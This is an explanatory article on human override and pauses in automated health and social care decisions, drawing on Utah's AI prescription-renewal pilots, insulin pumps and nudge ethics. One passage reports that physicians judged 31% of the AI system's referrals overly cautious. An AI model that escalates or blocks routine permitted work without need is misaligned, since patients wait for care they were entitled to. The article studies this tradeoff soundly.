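# Human override and interruption of automated decisions in health and social care

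## What it means to interrupt or override a decision in care

Human override in health and social care is a person's power to stop, change or replace what an automated system does to someone's treatment or support. These systems include hospital software that checks prescriptions, pumps that adjust doses automatically, sensors that monitor care-home residents at night, and scoring tools that set how much home help a person receives. Some only make a *recommendation*, which takes effect if a person adopts it. Others make an *automated decision*, which takes effect unless a person changes it. For example, a suggested dose has no effect if the doctor overlooks it, but a dose change scheduled by a pump reaches the patient unless someone intervenes.

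Much of what such software does, like reformatting the address on a prescription, needs no moment-to-moment supervision. Sending the prescription to a pharmacy, however, is a *consequential step*, meaning an action or decision that can materially change a person's health, safety, liberty, money or access to care. A *pause* is a point where the process stops before a consequential step so that a person can learn of the step and respond.

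### One prescription renewal, from request to tablet

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions in Utah, in a pilot for which the state waived some of its licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes in detail how a renewal request is handled. Suppose a man has run out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the pilot's list of about 190 medicines.

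In Utah's Doctronic pilot, users of the web application must acknowledge a disclosure before any clinical question appears. It tells them that they are dealing with generative AI and may complain to the state. This is a *soft stop*, an interruption that the user can pass alone by acknowledging it or giving a reason. A request for an opioid would meet a *hard stop*, which blocks the action altogether or lets it proceed only with a third party's permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the pilot, describes hard stops of this kind for controlled substances.

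The patient then proves his identity through an outside verification service and photographs his pill bottle. If the software cannot match the name or read the label, the request ends with an email address for technical support, and possibly without any clinician learning of it. If the match succeeds, the system queries Surescripts, an American electronic prescribing network. A newer prescription at a different dose sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for, whether it works and what else he takes, and asks about side effects, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Answers that conflict or fall outside clinical guidelines also send the case to a physician. The patient can also send the case to a physician at any point, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that he does not have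 to give a reason.

If none of this happens and the software concludes that a renewal is appropriate, the consequential next step is sending the prescription to the pharmacy. In the pilot's first phase, a physician must review and approve every renewal before it is sent. In later phases, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy, so a physician can no longer intervene at this point.

The pharmacist sees a marking that the renewal came from an AI system. By itself, this marking is a *passive notice*, meaning displayed information that requires no response. She may disregard it or refer the renewal to a Doctronic physician before dispensing. Once she has handed over the tablets, the patient has the last chance to intervene, but would need a reason not to take them.

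### Who interrupts whom

These safeguards work and fail in different ways, though people often describe all of them as keeping a human "in the loop".

In a prescribing alert, a machine interrupts a person. A hospital doctor enters an order, and the software detects a dangerous combination of drugs and displays a warning. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe soft stops, which usually require only an acknowledgement, and hard stops, which may hold the order until the doctor has consulted, say, a pharmacist. If the alert fails to appear, or she clicks past it, her own decision stands unchecked. The typical weakness of alerts is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to warnings because they receive many that are irrelevant or repeated. For example, a nurse may silence a bed alarm that has sounded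 all night for a resident turning over. Feldman and colleagues list alert fatigue and poor design among the reasons users ignore soft stops. A later section covers the evidence on alerts.

Software can also pause before its own action and wait for a person to respond, as Doctronic's does in the first phase. If no one responds, the software should not act. Pausing in every case lets people catch errors that the software has missed, but a pause that needs a trigger happens only if the software detects a problem or a patient or pharmacist notices one first.

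Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it. So out of every 100 requests, the first physician wanted more information on six or seven recommended renewals, and about two satisfied neither physician. Without a pause for review in every case, those would have gone to the pharmacy. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the figures could easily change.

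High agreement between physicians and the software also does not show how carefully the physicians checked, because it can result from good software or from reviewers who have stopped checking. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a physician with a long queue might approve a prescription renewal although the record in front of her shows an overdue kidney test.

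In the remaining arrangement, a person interrupts a system without being prompted by it. A nurse presses stop on an infusion pump, or an assessor rejects the category a scoring tool has given an applicant for home care. The person has to notice the problem, find the control, and know what the system will do once stopped. A system's *fallback state* is the condition it enters when it is stopped, fails or receives no answer. Stopping a pump may be wrong if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, so a pump that just stops without sounding an alarm has a poor fallback state. Utah has specified a fallback state for its newer pilots, in which software diagnoses and treats a few conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the platform to return to physician review of every case after a severe adverse event or critical failure.

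One product can contain all three arrangements. Doctronic's disclosure interrupts the patient, its software waits for a physician, and its pharmacists can halt a renewal after the software has finished processing it. A buyer who asks only whether there is a human in the loop will therefore learn very little, even if the answer is a truthful "yes".

### Override, review and mere sight

In an *override*, a person with the authority to do so replaces the system's output in a particular case with their own decision, in time to affect the outcome. A *review* is the reconsideration of a decision after a person or system has made it, including an appeal by the person affected. The Utah pilots move from override to review in stages, while physicians continue to look at the same kind of prescription.

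The table compares Doctronic's schedule, taken from the agreement, with that of Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. The Nolla details come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| Phase | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: acne treatment | What the physician has |
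|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Every prescription for the first 100 patients, before it goes; two physicians look | An override |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Every prescription for the next 400 patients, weekly, afterwards | A review |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | At least 10% of prescriptions, monthly | A review of a sample |

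(Doctronic's first phase originally covered 250 patients in all. The state later changed the threshold to 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines, with its own approval still necessary for the move.)

Suppose Nolla's software fails to exclude a pregnant patient, although its rules require it to, and a physician discovers this four days later. The physician can phone her, and the company can fix the fault before it affects anyone else. Both steps are useful, but neither can undo the four days in which she could have been using the medicine. That delay may be tolerable for an acne cream, but much less so for a blood thinner such as apixaban, which is on Doctronic's list.

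This distinction underlay a public dispute in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, arguing that every refill calls for clinical reassessment by a licensed practitioner. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was already approving every renewal before transmission. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it cannot apply to the later phases, where the state relies instead on the safety record from the first. The campaign group Public Citizen objected to this change in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), writing that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

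A physician's name stays on the prescription in every phase. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the state does not take licensing enforcement action against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. So in the later phases, the name does not show that the physician saw the renewal beforehand or could have stopped it.

To override an automated decision, a person needs a way to change it, permission to do so, and notice in time to act. An assessor may see on her screen that the software has placed a frail man in too low a funding band. If she has no way to alter the band, she has only been notified of the decision, however well she understands the mistake. The dispute over Australia's home-care algorithm, which a later section covers, concerns this situation. A care worker may have an override button but lack her employer's permission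 to press it, and a night nurse may have both but learn of the dose only after the pump has delivered it.

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, propose that anyone buying diagnostic software ask whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking clinical effect. They apply this test to chest X-ray software for tuberculosis in Tanzania, which was designed to work where no trained reader is present. They argue that patients there do not learn that software has classified their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it before the next step. Brown and Yamoah relied on published studies and deployment guides and did not interview patients, so their account is better evidence of how the programmes were meant to run than of what happens in each clinic. The test does not depend on the details of the Tanzanian case. It also applies however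 accurate the software is, because a person with active tuberculosis who receives a false negative is sent home without a chance to question the result.

The design of a screen can steer people away from an override even when they are genuinely able to use it. A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or making them much more burdensome, such as a large button for continuing with the AI above a small link for reaching a physician. *Compulsion* means removing an option, or making refusal so burdensome that it is not a real choice. A care home that admits only people who accept a camera in the bedroom compels them if it has the only vacancy within reach of their family. Charging for an option can also be a form of compulsion. Patients in Utah's newer treatment pilots can ask for a consultation with a human physician free of charge;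 a fee would remove that option for anyone who could not pay, even if it still appeared on the screen.

### Where the decisions happen, and who wants the pause

A *hospital* has the most people available to respond when a system pauses. Clinicians are on duty at all hours, so a pump or prescribing system can reasonably require a response within minutes, though its alerts compete with those from every other device on the ward. A *care home* may have no doctor on site and, at night, only a handful of care workers for all its residents. Some residents have dementia and cannot easily object to a sensor or understand a warning. In a *private home*, the only person present may be the patient. Doctronic's customers are in this position, as are users of the Ghanaian phone chatbots that Brown and Yamoah describe. Those chatbots turn symptoms into a risk category or referral with no clinician involved.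 A pause that requires an internet connection excludes people without one, a limit that Drug Topics (2026) noted for the Utah service.

Local authorities, public agencies and insurers allocate care by deciding who qualifies for support and how much they will fund. An error in these decisions may take weeks to show up as missed meals or an exhausted spouse. There is usually time to override the decision, but it may be unclear whether anyone in the office has the authority to do so.

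People in these settings have different stakes in a pause, and the Utah figures quantify some of them. Physicians judged 31% of the system's referrals overly cautious, or about nine of every 100 requests. Those patients waited for a physician they arguably did not need. For another two in 100, neither reviewer was satisfied with the proposed renewal. A patient wants the delay in the second case and resents it in the first, but cannot tell beforehand which applies to him.

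The *developer*, which builds the system, sees the nine more readily than the two. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state has been less eager to do so. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system but acknowledged that reducing it would eventually improve access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also maintains that, under its agreements, companies gain nothing by escalating less. That is hard to accept in full, because each escalation takes a physician's time and somebody pays for it.

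*Clinicians* have a professional and a legal interest in the pause. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind the AI shares that responsibility. Physicians therefore have good reason to want to read the prescriptions issued in their names. Clinicians also stand to lose work to the software, although the Board's letter argues only about safety. In Nolla's pilot, the state addressed some of this concern by consulting the Board first and having a physician of the Board's choosing oversee the prescription reviews, as HealthDay reported.

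In social care, the people affected by a night sensor can have conflicting interests. A *resident* may want it off because it wakes her or because she dislikes being watched, while her *family*, who live two hours' drive away, want every movement to raise an alarm. The *care worker* has to leave another resident to answer that alarm. The *provider*, which runs the home and employs the care worker, pays for the staff who respond and must answer to the regulator if no one does.

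The *payer*, an insurer or a public body, can want opposite things from different systems. Doctronic's proposal cites estimates that patients who do not take their medicines as prescribed cost American health care $100 billion to $300 billion a year, which gives payers a reason to favour quick renewals. When software sets the size of a care package, the payer saves money while a request for more help goes unanswered, and spends more when an assessor overrides the software to increase the package.

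## Deciding which steps need a pause

Software has to pause before some steps if people are to do more than review what it has already done, but it would be useless if it paused before every step. Choosing where to pause starts with listing the system's steps.

### Listing and rating the steps

Whoever designs or buys the system should list, in order, everything it does between receiving information and changing someone's care. The list should include refusals and failures to respond, which are easy to forget. If prescription renewal software ends a request because it cannot read a pill bottle, the patient goes without his tablets, as he would if a doctor had refused him.

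Steps that cannot materially affect anyone drop off the list. Each of the others needs a rating on five points:

- **Severity** is how badly a plausible error could hurt the person affected.
- **Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo the harm, which differs from whether the software can undo the action. Staff can unlock a door in a second, but they cannot give a resident back the fortnight she spent behind it.
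- **Urgency** is what happens to the person while the system waits.
- **Likelihood of error** is how often the step will be wrong among the people who will actually use the system. A developer's test results may come from a very different group.
- **Reviewer's information** is what a reviewer would know that the software does not. A physician who reads the same answers on a screen can catch a slip in reasoning, but a nurse at the bedside can also see that the patient has turned grey.

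The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy becomes less willing to let companies test something as the potential harm from a wrong answer gets more severe and harder to undo. Severity and reversibility are sensible criteria for choosing what to exclude, but where a human check would help also depends on the time available and on what the reviewer can see.

The table gives rough ratings for four steps. Two come from automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts a diabetic person's insulin through the day using readings from a glucose sensor.

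| Step | Severity and reversibility | Urgency | Likelihood of error | What a reviewer adds | Where to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small insulin adjustment | Low; later adjustments can offset it | Minutes | Moderate, mostly trivial | Very little | Nowhere, within set limits |
| Unusually large insulin dose | High; nobody can remove injected insulin | Minutes | Higher, often from a typing mistake | What the person is about to eat | Before the dose |
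| Prescription renewal | Depends on the drug | Usually days | Low | Little, unless the reviewer contacts the patient | By drug group, and on warning signs |
| Ending a resident's access to the garden | High; lost time does not come back | Usually days | Unknown | A great deal | Always, before any lasting change |

### When a pause is worth its cost

These ratings supply the inputs to a simple calculation, which compares the same step with and without a pause.

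Let p be the chance that the step is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability d and so avoids harm H. On average, then, each pause gains p × d × H. The step is right with probability 1 − p. In that case the reviewer may wrongly stop it, with probability f, and cause a loss L, such as a patient going without a drug he needs. The pause also has two costs whether or not the step was right: the expected harm of delay, D, and the cost of the reviewer's attention, A. A pause is worthwhile when:

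p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × L + D + A

Everything here has to be in the same unit. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit is a day of moderate nausea and a serious hospital stay is roughly 100 units. Attention has to be converted too, because a nurse can't spend the minutes an approval takes with another patient.

In an invented example, a system is wrong 2% of the time (p = 0.02). Reviewers correct 60% of its errors (d = 0.6), and each correction avoids 100 units of harm (H = 100). They also wrongly stop 5% of correct steps (f = 0.05), losing 5 units each time (L = 5), and delay and attention together add a loss of 0.3 units per pause (D + A = 0.3). The benefit per pause is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 units and the total loss is 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.3 = 0.545 units, so the pause is worthwhile.

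If reviewers correct only 20% of errors, the benefit falls to 0.4 units and the pause is no longer worthwhile, even though the software is as dangerous as before. The break-even point is a correction rate of about 27%. Data on the software's accuracy cannot show whether reviewers exceed that rate, so someone has to test the reviewers (a later section covers how).

The software's error rate also has a break-even point. With reviewers back at 60%, the pause is no longer worthwhile once the software errs on fewer than about 0.9% of steps, or one in 110. A pause that was worthwhile at launch can therefore waste attention after the software improves.

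Even when pausing every case is worthwhile on average, pausing only some of them can also be better. Suppose the original system handles 1,000 cases, of which 20 are wrong, and a warning rule flags 100 cases containing 12 of the errors. Among the flagged cases the error rate is 12%, so a pause gains 7.2 units per case and loses about 0.52. Among the other 900 the error rate is just under 0.9%, so a pause gains 0.53 units per case and loses 0.55. Pausing only the flagged cases is slightly better overall than pausing all of them, and takes a tenth of the reviewers' time. This advantage depends entirely on how well the rule picks out errors. If it flagged cases at random, the 100 would contain about two errors, and pausing only those cases would lose most of the protection.

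Each new pause also makes reviewers a little less attentive at the others, which raises the attention cost A and lowers d. It makes sense to add the most valuable pause first and recalculate before adding the next.

### Whether greater risk always calls for more review

Many clinicians think riskier steps need more human review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board took roughly this position on prescription renewals in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 doctors and medical students, urged the Board to preserve physician oversight.

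The calculation partly supports them. If H rises from 100 to 1,000 units and nothing else changes, even the reviewers who correct only 20% of errors produce a benefit of 4 units, well above the cost.

But the burden of delay usually rises with H, because some of the most dangerous situations in medicine are also the most urgent. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart that has gone into a lethal rhythm, and the patient would probably die while waiting for a cardiologist to approve the shock. In the invented example, if the burden of delay and attention is 2 units instead of 0.3, the total burden is 2.245 units. A reviewer who caught every error would gain only 2 units, so better staffing could not make the pause worthwhile.

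Reviewers who rarely detect errors still add delay and wrongly stop some correct steps. They may also make other people less careful. For example, a pharmacist who believes that a physician has already checked a prescription has less reason to check it herself. The calculation leaves out this last effect, so it probably overstates the value of weak review.

Tuberculosis screening in Tanzania is a harder case, because the software is far from perfect and there is often nobody to check its results. Brown and Yamoah cite an early validation of one product, CAD4TB, which found that the software would give a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it 84% of the time. Errors are common enough to justify a second look, but making every X-ray wait for a trained reader could leave infected people untreated for weeks. Pausing for borderline scores,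 or when a patient asks, seems more defensible than reviewing every X-ray or none, provided that somebody is available to respond.

Greater risk calls for stronger safeguards, but approving each case is only one kind. Another is setting limits in advance, as when a cardiologist programs the heart rates at which a defibrillator may act.

### Setting limits in advance

With an *advance limit*, a person decides beforehand what the software may do alone, and any step outside the limit is paused or blocked. This lets one careful decision cover thousands of later steps.

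Automated insulin delivery shows why letting software act without a pause for approval is sometimes the only workable option. Many systems adjust the insulin flow every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the user spent 30 seconds approving each adjustment, she would spend almost two and a half hours a day on it and never sleep through a night. Her review would also add little, because she would see the same sensor reading the software had already used. If one adjustment is slightly too high, the software can reduce the next few.

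A large insulin dose before a meal justifies a pause, because insulin keeps working for hours and too much can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. The user can also check the dose against what is on her plate, which the pump cannot do. Suppose she means to enter 9 grams of carbohydrate and types 90. At one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the pump would prepare 9 units instead of 0.9. A request to confirm an unusually large dose gives her a chance to notice the mistake, and it takes a few seconds on the rare occasions when it appears.

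A clinician and the user can decide together what counts as an unusual dose, based on her ordinary doses, and they should revisit the figure when her weight, diet or other medicines change. Besides a limit on each dose, the system needs a limit on the total it can deliver over several hours, because many permitted doses can add up to a dangerous amount. A good test is to assume that the software goes wrong in the worst direction and uses everything the limits allow. If the result would put the user in hospital, the limits are too loose, however rarely the software errs.

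The system also needs a safe fallback state. If its next step would exceed a limit while the user is asleep, it should stay within the limit and sound an alarm. The later section on stopping and resuming covers how a pump does this safely.

Unlike case-by-case approval, limits set in advance can cover only the situations people foresaw, so a patient who is unusual in an unexpected way may pass through them. This is a reason to combine limits with a few warning signs that trigger a pause.

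### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic combines the two. Most of its protection in the later phases comes from advance limits. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only a physician can start a drug or change its dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Holland & Knight describes similar limits in August AI's newer refill pilot, which covers stable adults taking existing maintenance drugs that are not controlled substances and does not allow dose changes. That pilot also screens for suicidal thoughts.

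The pilot also limits which drugs the AI can renew. It excludes controlled substances, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had removed all injectable drugs for safety. That rules out insulin. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot also excludes drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and pain management, although the formulary in the signed agreement includes ibuprofen, naproxen and other common painkillers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets that can be habit-forming.

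Excluding habit-forming drugs from automation makes more sense than pausing for human review, because an error rate measured among honest patients is a poor guide when some users try to deceive the software. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities of this kind in Doctronic's system, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

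Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician had to approve every renewal of the remaining drugs. In the later phases, a physician has to review a renewal beforehand only if there is a warning sign, such as a possible complication from the drug, or if the patient or pharmacist asks. Fierce Healthcare describes a check of only 10% of cases in the second phase, but under the signed agreement physicians review every case afterward.

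The pilot's early results give rough values for p and f. The 3% of recommended renewals that satisfied neither physician can stand in for p. In about another 6%, the first physician held up a renewal that the second considered appropriate, so f is about 6%. If we keep the invented values for the other burdens of a pause, the total burden is about 0.59 units per pause, and pausing is worthwhile only if d × H is more than about 20. If physicians correct 60% of the errors, the average harm per error must be at least 33 units.

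An unnecessary renewal of vitamin E, which is on the list, would fall far below that, while a wrong renewal of the blood thinner apixaban could far exceed it. The evidence so far points to mild errors. In the first months, Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. But those are the company's own ratings, and a few hundred cases would probably not include a rare disaster.

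The results do not include a value for d. A case counts as agreement even if the software and both physicians make the same mistake. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board, reports that physicians agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. This suggests some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between physicians, but it does not show how many dangerous renewals a physician would catch.

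The number may well be modest, because the reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, leading the clinician to consider whether the drug is responsible. A remote physician reading a transcript can do that only if the patient mentioned the symptom to the software. In Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello says that a patient who has no visit also misses a chance for preventive care. The limit on renewals between visits restores that chance at least in part, but remote approval of the software's work does not.

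Utah moves each group of drugs out of the first phase separately, which fits this reasoning well, but it uses the same threshold of 250 prescriptions for every group, which fits less well. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases). That might be acceptable for antihistamines. For a drug where each error does 1,000 units of harm, the pause in the invented example remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below about 0.09%, and it would take more than 3,000 renewals without a serious error to show that. The state can demand more evidence for riskier drugs before it approves a move, but it would be better to write the higher figure into the terms.

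Delay can be harmful with blood thinners, because a patient who runs out of apixaban can be at greater risk of a stroke within days. The drugs that most need a physician's attention can therefore be the ones for which waiting is most dangerous. The review could start a week or two before the tablets run out, or the pharmacist could dispense a few days' supply while the physician looks at the case.

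### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. A system might err in only 0.8% of cases overall, just below the break-even point in the invented example, but in 10% of cases among the 5% of patients who answer its questions in a second language. For those patients, a pause would be worth more than ten times its cost. Designers should run the figures separately for any group the software may serve badly. They should also be clear that the provider pays for the reviewer's time while the patient suffers the harm from errors, because a provider that counts only its own costs will install too few pauses.

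The inputs are also uncertain, often by a factor of ten. If the harm in the invented example could be anywhere from 30 to 300 units, the benefit of the pause ranges from 0.36 to 3.6, and it must exceed 0.545 to justify the pause. Starting with a pause is reasonable in this case, because reviewing cases produces the evidence needed to decide whether to keep it. The calculation leaves out the value of that evidence. Utah's staged approach relies on such evidence, and under the state's terms a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance.

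A more basic problem is that some decisions require a pause as a matter of right, whatever a calculation of its benefits shows. When a patient in Utah asks for a physician, nobody first works out whether the request is worth the physician's time. Decisions to restrict where a person may go belong in the same category.

A care home resident with dementia might wear a tag that opens the garden door. If she stays out after dark twice in one week, the home's software might reclassify her as likely to wander and prepare to cancel the tag's access. A person should make that decision, after talking to her, even if the software's predictions are excellent. Weighing the falls prevented and staff time saved against some missed walks might well support locking the door. But that method would let enough convenience outweigh her liberty, and she would bear nearly all of the loss while the home took much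 of the gain.

That person will usually also know more than the software. A care worker may know that the resident goes out to feed a cat, and that she would happily come in if someone fed it at four o'clock.

If she is outside at two in the morning in January, waiting for a meeting would be dangerous. The software should alert a care worker at once, and the worker can go out and bring her a coat. This step needs no prior approval, because it doesn't restrict her. Ending her access to the garden can wait until morning.

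The same pause can do harm when it delays lifting a restriction. If every change to the tag needs a manager's approval, a resident who has recovered from a fall may stay locked in over a long weekend because the manager is away. The home can avoid this by giving each restriction an end date, so that the door opens for her again unless someone who has seen her decides otherwise.

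## Deciding whether a pause informs, nudges or compels

A pause gives someone the chance to change what software is about to do, but its design can make one answer much more likely than another. For example, a 78-year-old woman has taken zopiclone, a sleeping tablet, every night for years. Such drugs make older people more likely to fall, so her surgery's software draws up a plan to reduce her dose gradually. Her doctor is willing to prescribe either the smaller or the usual dose and has left the choice to her. Before sending the next prescription, the software pauses and shows her a screen on her phone.

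The screen could show both options and wait. It could also preselect the reduction, require a reason whenever she chooses her usual dose, or block the usual dose entirely. Every version includes a pause, but some give her much less control than others.

### The case for steering, and the alternatives

The best-known argument for steering people comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they argue that an institution may try to move people towards choices that will make them better off, as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. One of their examples is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put something first, and she can't simply follow customers' preferences, because those depend partly on the order. Putting the fruit before the desserts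 then seems better than any alternative, and customers can still choose dessert.

Medical choices can be just as sensitive to presentation. Sunstein and Thaler cite research in which people were far more willing to have a risky procedure when told that 90% of patients were alive after five years than when told that 10% were dead. Doctors showed the same effect.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that it matters whether anyone intends the influence. Collins quotes them in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* as saying that deliberately shaping a person's choices "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the person would have chosen just as badly without it. Gingerich (2015) quotes their stronger claim that attempts to undermine someone's control over her own deliberation are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion. That seems exaggerated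 for a ticked box that the woman can untick. But hidden influence is harder to contest, and according to socialscience.international's *Daniel Hausman*, Hausman and Welch also suggested that citizens may find openly coercive policies easier to monitor. The woman knows what to complain about if the surgery refuses to send her usual dose, but she may never find out that she had a choice if she overlooks a ticked box.

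But relying on reasons alone can fail people by their own standards. Someone might read the evidence, decide to cut down, and then put it off every month for three years. A ticked box would help them do what they had already decided to do.

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudging is often too weak. In *Against Autonomy*, she defends *coercive paternalism*, laws that force people to act in their own interest. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't believe a warning, most of us would grab his arm. Conly argues that many ordinary mistakes are similar, because people reason badly in predictable ways and information often fails to correct them. We already accept that patients need a prescription for many drugs, since most people cannot judge the risks even after a lot of reading. She writes that nudging gives us "the worst of both worlds" because it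 manipulates people and still lets them make the mistake.

But the antifreeze drinker wants a sports drink, so stopping him serves his own aim. The woman may prefer to sleep even though she understands that she could fall. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014), a response to Conly, warns that coercion might impose an "alien weighting of our own values". She cares about both her sleep and her hips, and a block takes away her choice about how much of one to give up for the other. Conly could reply that her cost-benefit test includes the psychological burden of interference. But applying that test to this woman requires knowing how bad her nights are without the tablet, and software written for thousands of patients does not have that information.

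Some psychologists prefer *boosts*, which improve a person's ability to decide. A boost might be a drawing of 100 people her age that shows how many would fall in a year with the tablet and how many without it, plus a short lesson in reading such drawings. She keeps the skill and can use it to reject the surgery's advice as easily as to accept it. But learning takes effort, and people often face medical decisions when they are tired, frightened or in pain.

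*Sludge* is friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want, such as a long form or a phone queue. Some friction usefully gives hasty people time to reconsider. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that an employer might require a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before an employee can leave a pension plan. But friction is harder on people with less stamina. A retired lawyer will get through three screens of questions, while a woman with arthritic fingers and poor eyesight may give up, even if her reasons for keeping the tablet are just as good.

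### Five questions about a pause

These arguments disagree about what is acceptable, but they point to much the same features of a pause. Anyone judging one can ask:

1. Are all the options still open?
2. Does the influence work by giving reasons?
3. Does the system disclose it?
4. Does it favour one answer?
5. What does refusal cost?

A pause compels if it removes an option or makes refusing so burdensome that it is not a real choice, however politely the pause is worded. It nudges if every option remains open with at most a modest burden, but it favours one by some means other than reasons. Otherwise it informs. Disclosing the influence does not change which of these a pause does, but it matters a great deal to whether the pause is defensible, because people can only resist influence they know about.

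The table applies the questions to the sleeping tablet. "Refusal" means keeping the usual dose.

| Version of the screen | Options open? | Works by reasons? | Disclosed? | Favours one answer? | Cost of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral pause: both doses, with the benefits and harms of each | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | One tap, the same as accepting | Informs |
| Preselected default: the reduction is already ticked | Yes | No | Only if the screen points out the tick and explains it | Yes | Two taps, if she notices | Nudges |
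| Repeated justification: three typed reasons every month to keep the usual dose, one tap to reduce it | Formally | A little, since writing a reason may make her think | The demand is obvious, but its purpose may not be | Yes | Several minutes a month, or far more if she types with difficulty | Nudges some people and compels others |
| Block: the software will not send the usual dose | No | No, even if it gives reasons | Yes | Yes | She cannot refuse without someone else's permission | Compels |

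Repeated demands for justification are the hardest to classify because their effect depends on the user. A single request for a reason is a soft stop that most people can pass in seconds, but three requests a month could make someone with a tremor give up. Designers should therefore assess the effort of refusing for the users who will find it hardest.

A recommendation can pass the test even if it favours one answer. If the screen states that her doctor advises a smaller dose because she fell in March, she can weigh that reason and reject it. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, would still call this warning a nudge, but an "educative" one rather than an "architectural" one such as automatic enrolment. That is mostly a difference in labels. For someone buying or approving a system, it is more useful to know whether the influence would still work if the user thought about it.

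### How a pause starts to push

A designer can turn the neutral screen into a nudge without removing anything from it, most easily by changing the wording. Buttons marked "Keep me safe" and "Continue at my own risk" offer the same two options as buttons marked "Smaller dose" and "Usual dose". A statistic can also nudge people, so the screen should state both how many people fall and how many do not.

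Defaults influence choices more strongly, for several reasons that Sunstein and Thaler set out. People take a default as a hint about what sensible people do, they put off the small effort of changing it, and they value something more once they regard it as theirs. In this case these effects conflict, because the smaller dose is ticked by default but the woman already thinks of the usual dose as hers. *“Nudge” in the clinical consultation* distinguishes nominal from effective freedom of choice, because few people leave opt-out schemes though all could. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence that users agree with a default.

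One answer often ends up taking more effort than the other by accident. For example, a programmer adds a comment box to the riskier answer so that the surgery has a record, then a manager makes the box compulsory, and that answer now takes ten times as long as the other. Counting the taps and seconds each answer takes would reveal the imbalance.

Such pressure can still be legitimate. The review *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* found support for nudges that are transparent, proportionate, respectful of deliberation and in line with the person's long-term welfare. The woman's own aims should count for most. If she told her doctor that she wanted to come off the tablets but kept putting it off, a pre-ticked reduction with a visible note ("You asked us to suggest this") helps her. The same tick exploits her inertia if she never said so and the surgery is using it to meet a target for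 prescribing fewer sleeping tablets.

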